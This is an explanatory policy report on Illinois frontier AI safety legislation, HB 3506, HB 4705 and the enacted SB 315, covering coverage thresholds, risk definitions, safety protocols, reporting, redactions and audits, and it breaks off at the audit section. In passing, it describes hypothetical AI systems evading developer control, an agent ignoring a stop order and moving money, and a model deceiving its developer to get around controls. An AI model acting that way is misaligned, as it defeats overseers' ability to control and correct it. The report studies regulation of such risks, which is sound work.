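# Illinois HB 3506: What Daniel Didech's Frontier AI Safety Bill Would Require

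## The bill, its three versions and the developers it covers

House Bill 3506 is a proposed Illinois law that would set safety requirements for companies that spend very large sums on the computing used to train artificial intelligence models. Daniel Didech, a Democrat from Buffalo Grove, filed it in the Illinois House of Representatives in February 2025 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act. Each company would have to publish and follow a safety and security protocol, a document describing how it manages the most serious risks from its models. It would also have to report to the public regularly, hire an outside auditor every year and protect employees who raise concerns. The bill passed one committee but never reached a vote of the full House. In July 2026 a different bill that Didech sponsored in the House, Senate Bill 315, became law. It covers much of the same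 ground but uses different criteria to decide which companies are covered and defines dangerous outcomes differently.

HB 3506 opens with findings, the statements of fact and purpose that legislatures often place at the start of a law. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, the bill as Didech first filed it, the findings begin with the benefits of AI for medicine, climate science and education. They then describe two dangers that could arise if AI is not properly subject to human controls. People could use future AI to create and spread biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and future models might themselves cause serious harm "with limited human intervention." Both later versions of the bill keep these findings almost word for word.

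### From filing to the Rules Committee

Didech filed the bill on 7 February 2025. On 11 March the Rules Committee, which assigns House bills to other committees, sent it to the Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, & IT Committee. Didech filed an amendment on 18 March. Two days later the committee voted 7 to 4 to adopt it, and 7 to 4 again to send the amended bill to the House floor. These dates come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 3506* (2025). The General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2025) lists the four votes against as David Friess, Norine Hammond, Paul Jacobs and Jeff Keicher, who are all Republicans.

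Miller (2025), in *AI safety bill advances to Illinois House floor*, reported that the technology industry and other business groups opposed the bill, and that the committee advanced it after Didech agreed to keep working on amendments. The House gave the bill its second reading, the stage for floor amendments, on 26 March and held it there. On 8 April Didech filed another amendment, presumably the further work he had promised the committee, but the House never adopted it. On 11 April the bill and the pending amendment went back to the Rules Committee under Rule 19, the House rule for measures that miss a deadline.

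The only later entry is from 21 January 2026, when Representative Matt Hanson signed on as a co-sponsor. FastDemocracy's *HB 3506* (2025), a tracking service's June 2026 copy of the action list, also ends with that entry. The bill formally remains pending until the 104th General Assembly ends in January 2027, but by June 2026 its subject had moved into another bill.

Each of Didech's two amendments deleted everything after the enacting clause (the formula "Be it enacted" that opens an Illinois law) and put a complete new bill in its place. There are therefore three full texts, and they disagree on important points:

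- The introduced text is the bill as filed on 7 February 2025.
- The committee text is the first *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), which the committee adopted on 20 March. It is the version that stands.
- The unadopted floor amendment is the second *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), filed on 8 April. It has no legal standing, though it is the best evidence of where Didech was willing to give ground.

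Readers can easily pick up the wrong version because the synopsis on the official status page still begins with a summary of the introduced text, then lists the committee's changes, and omits the floor amendment. That amendment would have changed the provisions on reporting, audits and employees, but kept the committee's coverage test and definition of dangerous outcomes.

### HB 4705 and SB 315

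Didech tried again with HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which was filed on 29 January 2026 and had its first reading on 6 February (Illinois General Assembly, *HB4705*, 2026). The bill combined rules for the most advanced models with rules for chatbots that minors are likely to use. It replaced HB 3506's dollar-based coverage test with one based on the amount of computation and company revenue. The bill went back to the Rules Committee on 27 March, but ten more representatives added their names on 8 May.

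SB 315, the measure that passed, entered the Senate in January 2025 as a bill to amend the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It cleared a committee that spring, then stalled on 11 April, the same day as HB 3506. In May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the whole loan text with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. An earlier Senate bill, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), had a similar title but never left that chamber. SB 315 was a practical vehicle because it had already been through its early Senate stages.

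The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch was its first House sponsor, but he transferred sponsorship to Didech the same day he took it on. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 on 27 May, and it had cleared both chambers by 29 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. It is now Public Act 104-0538, which this report calls the 2026 Act.

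Hammond and Keicher, who had voted against HB 3506 in committee, both co-sponsored SB 315. The industry's position had also shifted. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) quotes statements of support from Anthropic and OpenAI. One likely reason is that California and New York had passed their own laws in the meantime. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three state laws as nearly identical, apart from the annual audit that Illinois added. A third similar law adds less burden for a company that must already comply with two. HB 3506 predated all three laws and used its own terms.

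Didech's argument had also changed. The 2025 findings concern what future AI might do, but at the signing he cited events that had already happened, including an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility, as Dougherty reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

### Which companies the bill covers

All three texts regulate developers of foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The introduced text also required that training use self-supervision, in which a model learns from data that supplies its own answers, for example by predicting the next word of a sentence. The committee text replaced that condition with a requirement that the model be "designed for generality of output," which makes the definition less dependent on one training method.

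The introduced text defines a "developer" as anyone who has trained at least one foundation model with computing worth at least $100 million at the market price of cloud computing, meaning computing rented from a data center. This rental price applies even to companies that own their chips, whose own costs might be well below it.

That test has two weaknesses. It has no time limit, so one large training run makes a company a covered developer permanently. The introduced text also doesn't specify the date to use when calculating a run's cost, and a run that cost $120 million at the time might cost $60 million to repeat a few years later.

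The committee text dealt with both. It renames the regulated company a "large developer" and sets two conditions, which a company must meet together:

1. It has developed a foundation model with computing worth at least $5 million, at US cloud prices when training of that model began.
2. Within the preceding 12 months, it has developed one or more foundation models with computing worth at least $100 million in total, at average US cloud prices when it used the computing.

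Four invented companies show the difference. Each has spent $120 million at the prices of the time, and none has trained any other models.

| Company | Introduced text | Committee text |
|---|---|---|
| A: one $120 million run three years ago | Covered, if the old price counts | Not covered: nothing in the past 12 months |
| B: one $120 million run this year | Covered | Covered |
| C: twelve $10 million models in the past year | Not covered: no single model reaches $100 million | Covered: every model passes $5 million and the total is $120 million |
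| D: thirty $4 million models in the past year | Not covered: no single model reaches $100 million | Not covered: no model reaches $5 million |

The argument for the change is that it covers developers like Company C, which the introduced text would have left out. A developer with a dozen substantial models could be as important as one with a single very large model. The drawback is that Company A owes nothing under the committee text because it has stopped training, even though its three-year-old model may still have millions of users. Company B will be in the same position a year from now if it trains nothing else.

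Company D would be a large developer if it had ever trained one $5 million model. The $5 million condition has no time limit, and the $100 million total includes foundation models of any size, so all thirty of D's small models would count toward it. A group of companies might avoid being covered by spreading its training across subsidiaries, since the definition applies to "a person" and has no rule for adding up affiliates' costs.

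The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the 2026 Act) measures training in computing operations rather than dollars. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Anyone who trains or starts to train one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers must meet most of the Act's duties, while smaller ones have a few, such as reporting serious incidents.

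To compare the two approaches, suppose for illustration that 10^26 operations cost $100 million to rent today. Company B's run then comes to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which makes B a frontier developer, and a large one if its revenue is high enough. If computing cost twice as much three years ago, Company A's $120 million bought only 0.6 × 10^26 operations, so A is not a frontier developer. Companies C and D are not frontier developers either, since the Act does not add up separate models. But the Act does count later fine-tuning and other material modifications toward a model's total, so C could be covered if its twelve models were successive reworkings of one original. At 10^25 operations each, the latest would total 1.2 × 10^26.

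As computing gets cheaper, it takes more operations to reach a $100 million threshold. If *p* is the price of one operation, the threshold is $100 million ÷ *p* operations, so halving the price doubles it from 10^26 operations to 2 × 10^26. If the price halved in a year, a model that just met the introduced text's test last year would cost $50 million to train this year, and a new company training an equivalent model would not be covered. The committee text has the same effect because it uses the price of computing at the time of training.

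Whether that is a flaw depends on the law's purpose. A spending test keeps covering the leading companies, as long as they keep spending more, and exempts those that follow at lower cost. But if the concern is that a model could help someone build a weapon, the danger probably grows as such models become cheaper to train, because more people can train them, while a spending test covers fewer of them. The 2026 Act avoids this problem by counting computing operations instead of dollars, though its revenue condition still exempts small companies from the main duties. Neither test catches a developer who gets the same abilities out of less computing.

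HB 4705 would have let the Attorney General revise the thresholds by rule after a yearly review. The Attorney General would have considered, among other things, whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would apply to it. The 2026 Act does not grant this power. A state agency will recommend updates in an annual report from 2029, but the legislature would have to enact them.

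### What counts as a critical risk

Nearly every duty in HB 3506 depends on the term "critical risk." In the committee text it means a foreseeable and material risk that a large developer's development, storage or deployment of a foundation model will result in death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or in more than $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. The harm must also come about by one of three routes:

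- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack that a foundation model conducts or assists;
- conduct by a foundation model, with limited human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime must be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

An AI system that gives bad medical advice would not normally qualify, however many people it hurt, because the harm would not happen in any of the ways the bill lists.

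The introduced text was broader. It covered any foreseeable and "non-trivial" risk, whereas the committee text uses "material." No version defines either word. "Non-trivial" seems to exclude only negligible risks, while "material" suggests a risk large enough to affect a sensible person's decisions. It is unclear how a court would treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths, since the probability is small but the expected toll is one death.

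The introduced text also had a fourth route, a model "evading the control of its developer or user." The committee text removed it from the definition and mentions it only among the things a developer's testing must take into account. The definition still covers many such cases, because a model that escaped control and did enormous damage would often do so through a cyberattack or through conduct that would be criminal in a human. The change leaves out catastrophes caused by mistake. For example, an AI agent that runs a bank's payments might ignore an order to stop and mistakenly send $2 billion of customers' money to the wrong accounts. A foreseeable risk of that would count under the introduced text but probably not under the committee text, unless the error was bad enough to amount to recklessness or gross negligence.

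In every version, harm inflicted by an intervening human actor results from the developer's activities only if those activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. For example, if someone releases a nerve agent after consulting a model that merely repeated what any chemistry textbook contains, the developer has a good argument that the harm falls outside the definition. The developer loses that argument if the model guided the attacker through the steps where amateurs usually fail.

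The 2026 Act uses the term "catastrophic risk" and sets the casualty figure at more than 50 people, half the number in HB 3506. It also restores evading control as a separate route, so the runaway payments agent would be covered again. The causal link is also looser, since the model need only "materially contribute" to the harm. The Act is narrower in other ways. The harm must arise from a single incident, the list of crimes is cut to murder, assault, extortion and theft, and the weapons route requires "expert-level assistance" from the model. In place of the rule on intervening persons, the Act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in similar form elsewhere. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and does not treat a fall in share value as property damage.

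The Act sets the same damage threshold as HB 3506, more than $1 billion. Dougherty gives it as $1 million, but the figure in the statute is $1,000,000,000. A $1 million threshold would extend the law from catastrophes to fairly ordinary accidents.

### When the bill would take effect

None of the three texts of HB 3506 contains an effective date, so the state's default rule would apply. Under the statute in FindLaw's *Bills passed before June 1*, a bill without its own date that passes before 1 June takes effect on the following 1 January, or when it becomes law if that is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bills passed after May 31* sets the date for later bills at 1 June of the next calendar year, unless three-fifths of the members of each house vote for an earlier one. Had HB 3506 passed in the spring of 2025, it would have taken effect on 1 January 2026. If it passed in the last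 weeks of 2026, which is unlikely, it would take effect on 1 June 2027.

The 2026 Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin on 1 January 2028. Dougherty gives the 2028 date for the whole law. HB 3506 has no such grace period, so a large developer would need a published protocol on the day it took effect, and the reporting period for its first public report would begin that day.

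## The safety protocol, the periodic reports and incidents

HB 3506's central requirement is that each large developer "produce, implement, follow, and conspicuously publish" a safety and security protocol. All three texts use these words, and most of the bill's other duties depend on the protocol. The periodic reports give the results of the risk assessments a developer carries out under the protocol, and the annual audit checks whether the developer has followed it.

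"Follow" is the most important of the four verbs because it turns a company's own promises into legal obligations. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the major US AI companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to maintain safety policies and follow them. A company that breaks a voluntary policy mainly risks bad publicity. Under HB 3506, a company that broke its protocol would violate Section 15, and the Attorney General could sue. For example, if a company's protocol promised that outside biologists would test every new model before release, releasing one they hadn't tested would break the law even if the model turned out to be harmless. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how the California, New York and Illinois laws likewise make a developer's published commitments legally binding.

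A company can change its protocol without warning anyone beforehand, but it must publish any material change no later than 30 days after the change takes effect. It could relax its protocol on 1 June, release a model on 2 June that the old version would have ruled out, and publish the change on 1 July. The main protection against this is that the protocol must describe the conditions for changing it. If those conditions include a board vote, changing the protocol without one would be a violation. The 2026 Act has a similar 30-day limit, but it also requires a large frontier developer to publish a justification for the change and review its document at least once a year.

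### What the protocol must contain

The Illinois General Assembly's committee text lists twelve things that a protocol must describe "in detail." The last two both concern outside scrutiny and share an entry here:

- how, if at all, the developer leaves out models that pose only limited critical risks;
- the thresholds at which it would consider a critical risk intolerable, its justification for them, and what it will do if a model crosses one;
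- how it tests for critical risks, and how the tests allow for a model escaping control, or for someone misusing it, modifying it, running it with more computing power or using it to create another model;
- how it will decide whether and how to deploy a model that poses critical risks;
- the physical, digital and organizational security that should stop insiders and outsiders from gaining dangerous access to its models;
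- any safeguards it uses to reduce critical risks, and how it judges their effectiveness and limits;
- how it will respond if a catastrophe happens or is about to happen;
- how it decides whether to reassess a model after modifying it, giving more people access to it or combining it with other software;
- when it will report incidents, and to whom;
- when it may or will change the protocol;
- which parts of the protocol, if any, give enough scientific detail for outsiders to assess its methods, which experts can see an unredacted version, and what other role financially disinterested third parties play.

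The Illinois General Assembly's introduced text has thirteen items, one more than the committee text. The committee text moves the extra item, how the developer will manage critical risks, into the opening words of the definition. It changes the testing item more, adding references to escape from control and extra computing power.

Computing power matters because a model often does better on a hard problem when it can work on it for longer. A company that tests a model with little computing power could underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with it. The creation of another model matters because someone could train a new model on the original's answers, and the copy might have much of the original's ability without its safeguards.

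The item on excluded models could settle some disputes before they arise. Gallagher gives an example from August 2025, when xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a safety policy that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. If the threshold had been in a protocol under HB 3506, xAI would have had to describe any such exclusion there. Without that description, the release would probably have been a violation.

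Other disputes arise from unclear wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher reports that OpenAI did not apply the full safeguards its policy seemed to require. The company called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear. Gallagher objects that no independent body could decide the question before the release. HB 3506 would not have created such a body, but a court could have decided the question afterward, and the annual auditor would have had to report any passage too unclear to check.

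### Descriptions without a safety standard

The list sets no minimum level of safety. A developer must describe its thresholds, but it chooses them itself. It must describe "any" safeguards it uses, but no provision requires a particular one, and the items on outside scrutiny repeatedly include the words "if any." HB 3506 also does not forbid a company from releasing a dangerous model.

Under HB 3506, a company can be in a better legal position if its safety protocol promises less. Suppose one company promises never to release a model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, while another writes that its chief executive will weigh the risks and benefits of each release. If both develop and release such a model, the first company has violated HB 3506. The second has not, provided that its chief executive did weigh the risks and benefits and the rest of its protocol is detailed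 enough.

That gives companies a reason to promise less, and some evidence suggests they respond to it. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it, instead of using its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the new document is much thinner and sets out levels of risk without binding the company to specific measures at each level. The more detailed policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped that policy's central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns on this issue, but the incentive would exist whatever Anthropic's reasons were.

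HB 3506 might have made it harder for a developer to publish one safety protocol and follow another. Its committee text defines the protocol as the set of protocols "used by a large developer to manage critical risks." If a company published a thin document while its staff worked from a fuller one, the Attorney General could argue that the fuller one was the real protocol and that the company had failed to publish it. The argument might not succeed, but it would be harder to make under the 2026 Act, whose definition lacks the words "used by."

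The case for relying on descriptions is that nobody yet knows what the right standards are. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring openness, because AI develops too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. If a legislature had enacted detailed testing rules in early 2025, some would probably be out of date by now. Publication also lets researchers, customers and rival companies compare protocols, which puts some pressure on a company whose protocol is obviously weak. The case is stronger for keeping technical detail out of a law than for leaving out standards altogether, since a legislature can forbid unreasonable risks without specifying how to test for them.

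HB 4705 tried to do that. The Illinois General Assembly's text of the bill requires a large frontier developer to write a plan that would, if it worked, prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk." The developer must also put appropriate safeguards in place when it deploys a new model, and must not use or deploy a model if doing so would pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The second invented company would therefore violate the bill however vague its plan was. But HB 4705 does not define "unreasonable." A court would presumably weigh the likelihood and scale of the harm against the model's benefits and the cost of further precautions, but the company would have to make that judgment first, without knowing what the court would consider unreasonable.

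The 2026 Act contains none of these three rules. It requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" from 2028. The framework covers ten topics, most of which overlap with HB 3506's list. It must also describe how the company uses national and international standards, how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out the framework, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. But the Act doesn't require a company to justify its thresholds, and it requires a description of how the company "approaches" each topic, while HB 3506 requires a description "in detail."

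HB 3506 has one provision that could stop a release. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction if a company's activities presented "an imminent threat of catastrophic harm to the public." But the Attorney General would need to learn of the danger in time, and the provision doesn't give companies a rule for deciding whether to release a model.

### The transparency report

The committee text requires a large developer to publish a transparency report at least every 90 days. The introduced text calls it a risk assessment report, but the contents are the same:

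- the conclusions of any risk assessments that the developer made under its protocol during the reporting period;
- for each type of critical risk, an assessment of the relevant capabilities of whichever model would pose the most risk without adequate safeguards, unless the assessment is the same as in the previous period;
- an explanation of any new deployment that raises the level of critical risk, including why and how the developer decided to go ahead and what safeguards it put in place.

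The capability assessment must include models that the company has not deployed. Suppose a company sells Model R and is still testing Model U, which is better at finding security flaws but worse at biology. The report would describe U's abilities for cyberattacks and R's for biological weapons. The bill does not expressly require the report to name U, but the public would learn that a model with its hacking abilities existed, perhaps months before anyone could buy it. The company couldn't leave U out by arguing that its filters would block dangerous requests, because the comparison assumes that adequate safeguards are absent.

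The duty to explain a deployment is narrower. It applies only if the new model would, without adequate safeguards, pose a higher level of critical risk than any model the company has already deployed. A model that only equals the most dangerous existing one needs no explanation. A new version of an old model with weaker safeguards probably needs none either, because the test ignores both models' safeguards. This is a serious gap, since removing a safeguard can make a model more dangerous in practice without making it more capable. The gap is smaller if the company's protocol calls for a new assessment in such cases, because the next report would then have to give the assessment's conclusion.

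HB 3506 defines "deploy" broadly enough to include a company's own use of a model, except use reasonably necessary to develop that model or to evaluate it or other models. Using a new model to run the company's customer service would count. On a literal reading, using it to write code for its successor would also count, because the exception for development covers only the model itself. A court might read the exception more broadly. The definition matters because a company could use a powerful model extensively without ever offering it to the public.

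### How late the reports would be

Each report covers the period from 120 days to 30 days before the company files it. A report filed on 30 June therefore covers 2 March to 31 May. The public would learn about a model deployed on 31 May from that report, 30 days later, but a model deployed on 1 June would not appear until the next report, around 28 September. The longest delay is about 120 days, which is the 30-day gap plus the 90 days between reports.

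The unadopted floor amendment would have doubled all of these numbers. Reports would have come every 180 days and covered the period from 240 to 60 days before each one. The 2026 Act instead requires a company to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

| | Committee text | Unadopted floor amendment | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a report is due | At least every 90 days | At least every 180 days | Before or at each deployment |
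| Period covered by a 30 June report | 2 March to 31 May | 2 November to 1 May | No fixed period |
| Shortest delay after deployment | 30 days | 60 days | None |
| Longest delay after deployment | About 120 days | About 240 days | None |

Four months is a long delay in this industry. A company might already have replaced a model by the time it explained why it had released it, and anyone who wanted to misuse the model would have had months to do so. The floor amendment would allow a delay of up to eight months, which would make the report mainly a historical record. In return, companies would write half as many reports and have more time to prepare each one.

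The Illinois General Assembly's text of the 2026 Act requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took under their framework. They can include this information in a system card, the technical document that AI companies often publish with a new model.

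These deployment reports become mandatory on 1 January 2027, a year before the framework. The Act requires large developers to include summaries of assessments made under that framework, so it is unclear how much their reports must contain during 2027. The gap may not matter much, since California's law already requires large developers to have a framework.

The Act requires public disclosure sooner than HB 3506 for models that a company releases, but requires less of it for models that the company keeps to itself. The Act defines "deploy" only as making a model available to someone else, so a company need not publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Large developers must instead send a state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see these summaries under the state's Freedom of Information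 Act.

### Test records and false statements

HB 3506 requires a large developer to record the tests it uses to assess critical risks, along with the results, and to keep those records for at least five years. The records must be detailed enough for qualified outsiders to repeat the tests. For a test of hacking ability, that would probably mean keeping the exact tasks, the instructions to the model, the tools it could use and the method of scoring, because small changes in any of these can alter the result.

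An auditor could use the records, which the company does not have to publish, to check whether a reassuring conclusion in a transparency report had a sound basis. However, the duty covers only tests that the company chose to run, and the bill does not expressly require the company to keep the model. If the company had deleted the version it tested, outsiders could repeat the procedure only on a different model. The 2026 Act has no equivalent duty to keep test records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests.

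HB 3506 also forbids a large developer to "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about its protocol, transparency reports and test records. A company could violate this rule by deliberately leaving an alarming test result out of a report, or if its spokesperson lied to a journalist about what the protocol required. A mistake, even a careless one, would not be a violation, because the company must know that the statement is false or misleading.

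The matching rule in the 2026 Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, even if the company does not know they are false or misleading. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely but carelessly told the public that its model could not help with a cyberattack would probably not violate HB 3506 but could violate the Act. The Act also covers statements unrelated to any required document but, unlike HB 3506 and HB 4705, does not mention omissions.

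### Incident reporting

HB 3506 does not itself require companies to report incidents. A company's protocol must describe when it will report incidents relevant to critical risk, and to whom, but the company chooses both. The wording implies that there must be some conditions for reporting, since this item omits the "if any" used elsewhere in the list. A protocol that ruled out all reporting might therefore be defective, but one that provided for a report only after a hundred deaths would arguably be enough. The company would be bound by any reporting commitment it made.

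The transparency report does not have to cover incidents either. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws and bills by the think tank CSIS, describes a similar Michigan bill, HB 4668, as also letting the developer decide whether and how to report incidents.

Both of the later Illinois measures set deadlines for reporting "critical safety incidents." HB 4705 would have given a frontier developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Attorney General. The 2026 Act requires a report to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours of when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both measures require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The enacted text of SB 315 sets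 the ordinary deadline at 72 hours, as Davis Wright Tremaine and METR report, although CSIS gives it as 15 days.

The Act is quicker than HB 4705 but covers fewer events. The difference is clearest when something has gone badly wrong but nobody has yet come to harm:

| Event | HB 4705 | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but nobody comes to harm | Report within 15 days | No duty to report |
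| A company loses control of a model, which injures one person | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| A company loses control of a model, which injures nobody but shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Report within 15 days | No duty to report, unless the model deceived the company to get around its controls |

The Act's most important omission is probably that a company need not report the theft of a model's weights until the theft has led to death or bodily injury. The best time to warn the authorities is before the thief has used the model, because someone who has the weights can run it without the company's monitoring and can try to train away its safeguards. Under HB 3506, the duty to report a theft would depend on what the company had promised in its protocol.

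## Redactions and the annual outside audit

All three texts of HB 3506 let a company redact parts of the documents it must publish, including its safety protocol and transparency reports. Otherwise, a full account of how the company tests its models for weapons skills could help someone build a weapon or show rivals how the company works. The Attorney General can still read the full versions, and an outside auditor must report any redaction that seems to break the rules.

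### What a developer may black out

In the Illinois General Assembly's introduced text, a redaction must be "reasonably necessary" for at least one of these purposes:

- protecting the developer's trade secrets;
- protecting public safety;
- protecting the national security of the United States;
- complying with federal or state law.

The bill doesn't let a company redact information just to avoid embarrassment. A company could black out the questions in a test of a model's knowledge of nerve agents, but if it skipped the test, it couldn't redact that fact. Trade secrets are the easiest ground to interpret broadly, because the bill doesn't define the term and a company could argue that almost any detail of its testing would help a competitor.

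The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. For example, the company might explain that it removed twelve test questions because they would help someone make a chemical weapon. The company must also keep the full document for at least five years and let the Attorney General inspect it on request, even if the Attorney General doesn't suspect a violation.

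Both amendments add grounds for redaction. The Illinois General Assembly's committee text also protects the auditor's trade secrets, such as a testing method that the auditor sells to other clients, and lets the auditor make its own redactions to the audit report before the developer publishes it. The unadopted floor amendment adds customer and employee privacy. A company could already remove personal details if a privacy law required it, so the new ground matters mainly for details that no law protects, such as the name of an engineer who made a mistake.

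The bill's fines do not cover the redaction rules, so a company would not be fined solely for redacting too much. The Attorney General could, however, ask a court to order the company to restore the text, or argue that a heavily redacted protocol does not count as published.

The Illinois General Assembly's 2026 Act requires redactions to be "necessary" rather than "reasonably necessary," which is slightly stricter. It adds the developer's cybersecurity as a ground for redaction and omits privacy and the auditor's trade secrets. Companies must still explain their redactions and keep the redacted information for five years, but the Attorney General has no right under the Act to inspect it on request. The Attorney General would probably need a formal investigation or a lawsuit to test a company's trade secret claim.

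### Hiring the auditor

At least once every calendar year, a large developer must "retain a reputable third-party auditor" to write a report. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the report, and a company could comply with the calendar-year rule by hiring one auditor in January and the next in December of the following year, 23 months later.

No version of the bill defines "reputable" or bars financial ties between the auditor and the developer. An auditor could own shares in the company or earn far more from consulting for it than from the audit. The term "third-party" would presumably rule out a subsidiary, but not much else. The omission is odd because the bill's list of protocol contents uses stricter wording, "financially disinterested third parties."

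The committee text adds a requirement that the auditor employ or contract at least one person who knows corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models. A compliance specialist alone could confirm that a required test took place, but might not notice that the company had run it with the model's web access switched off.

The developer must give the auditor everything it has produced to comply with the bill, including its test records, and any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. Those could include internal emails or the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. The rule covers only "materials," so it is less clear whether the auditor could insist on interviewing staff or running its own tests on a model.

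### What the audit can establish

The auditor's report must answer three questions:

1. Has the developer complied with its protocol, and if not, where has it failed?
2. Is any part of the protocol too unclear for the auditor to tell?
3. Does the auditor believe that the developer may have broken the redaction rules, or the rule against knowingly false or misleading statements?

The introduced text also required reporting instances of "ambiguous compliance," but the committee text dropped that requirement. The phrase would have covered cases where the protocol is clear but the available facts don't establish whether the company followed it. For example, a protocol might require two weeks of testing before a release, but the company's records might not show when testing began.

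None of the questions concerns whether the protocol is any good, so the advantage of promising less extends to the audit. If a developer released a model that it knew could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the auditor's finding would depend on the protocol:

| Promise in the protocol | What the developer did | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Never to release a model that can guide an amateur through making a chemical weapon | Released the model | Noncompliance |
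| To apply "appropriate" safeguards before any release | Added a simple filter for dangerous words | Too unclear to check |
| That the chief executive will read the test results before any release | The chief executive read the results and approved the release | Compliance |

A vague protocol at least produces a warning, which the Attorney General could use as evidence that the protocol fails the bill's "in detail" requirement, but a protocol that is weak and clearly written produces none.

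The 2026 Act has the same limitation. Scott Wisor, policy director of the nonprofit Secure AI, which helped shape the Act, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its safety framework, have the auditor confirm it, and still release something risky. Wisor wants outside evaluators to judge whether models are ready for release.

A compliance audit is still useful because outsiders can read a company's protocol but can't see whether the staff follow it. If they know the company follows its protocol, they can at least judge the company by what the protocol says.

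### Who would see the report

The introduced and committee texts require the developer to publish the audit report within 90 days of its completion. The unadopted floor amendment's largest change is to remove that duty. The developer would only have to keep the report for five years and let the Attorney General inspect the unredacted version on request.

A report that listed ten violations could then stay in the company's files, and the company would not have to send the Attorney General a copy or even say that the report was ready. An Attorney General who asked every large developer for its report each year could still enforce the law, but customers, researchers and journalists would usually learn nothing unless a case went to court. The drafting also looks hurried, because the amendment still lets the auditor redact information that the developer "is required to publish" under the audit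 section, which no longer requires the developer to publish anything.

Didech may have made this change to address business opposition. In its end-of-session report, the Illinois Chamber of Commerce opposed HB 3506 as "inherently problematic from a compliance perspective" and warned of "many trade secret concerns." It did not explain either point in detail.

The redaction rules address much of the trade secrets objection because the company decides what to remove before it publishes. The remaining danger is a leak by the auditor, who may see everything. HB 3506's audit rules do not require the auditor to keep what it learns confidential, so the company would have to require confidentiality in the contract.

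The complaint about compliance is harder to assess without cost figures. A $1 million audit would cost at most 1% of what a covered developer had spent on computing over the past year. But HB 3506 has no revenue condition, so it would also cover a startup that had spent $100 million of investors' money on computing and had not yet sold anything.

### The audit in the 2026 Act

SB 315 began with a much looser audit requirement. The first *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) to contain the AI provisions, filed on 11 May, required auditors to follow "best practices" but set no qualifications for them and did not forbid financial ties. Two days later the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, according to the newspaper company CNHI. HB 3506 is open to a similar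 complaint, although the committee text would require an auditor to have a good reputation and to hire two kinds of expert.

The Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, tightened these rules. Its audit provisions became law. CNHI reported that the amendments drew on requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

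Under the Act, an auditor must have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer may impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises or limiting note-taking. These measures guard against leaks better than HB 3506 does, but strict limits on notes would make it harder to check a long framework against thousands of records.

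The auditor's report must include:

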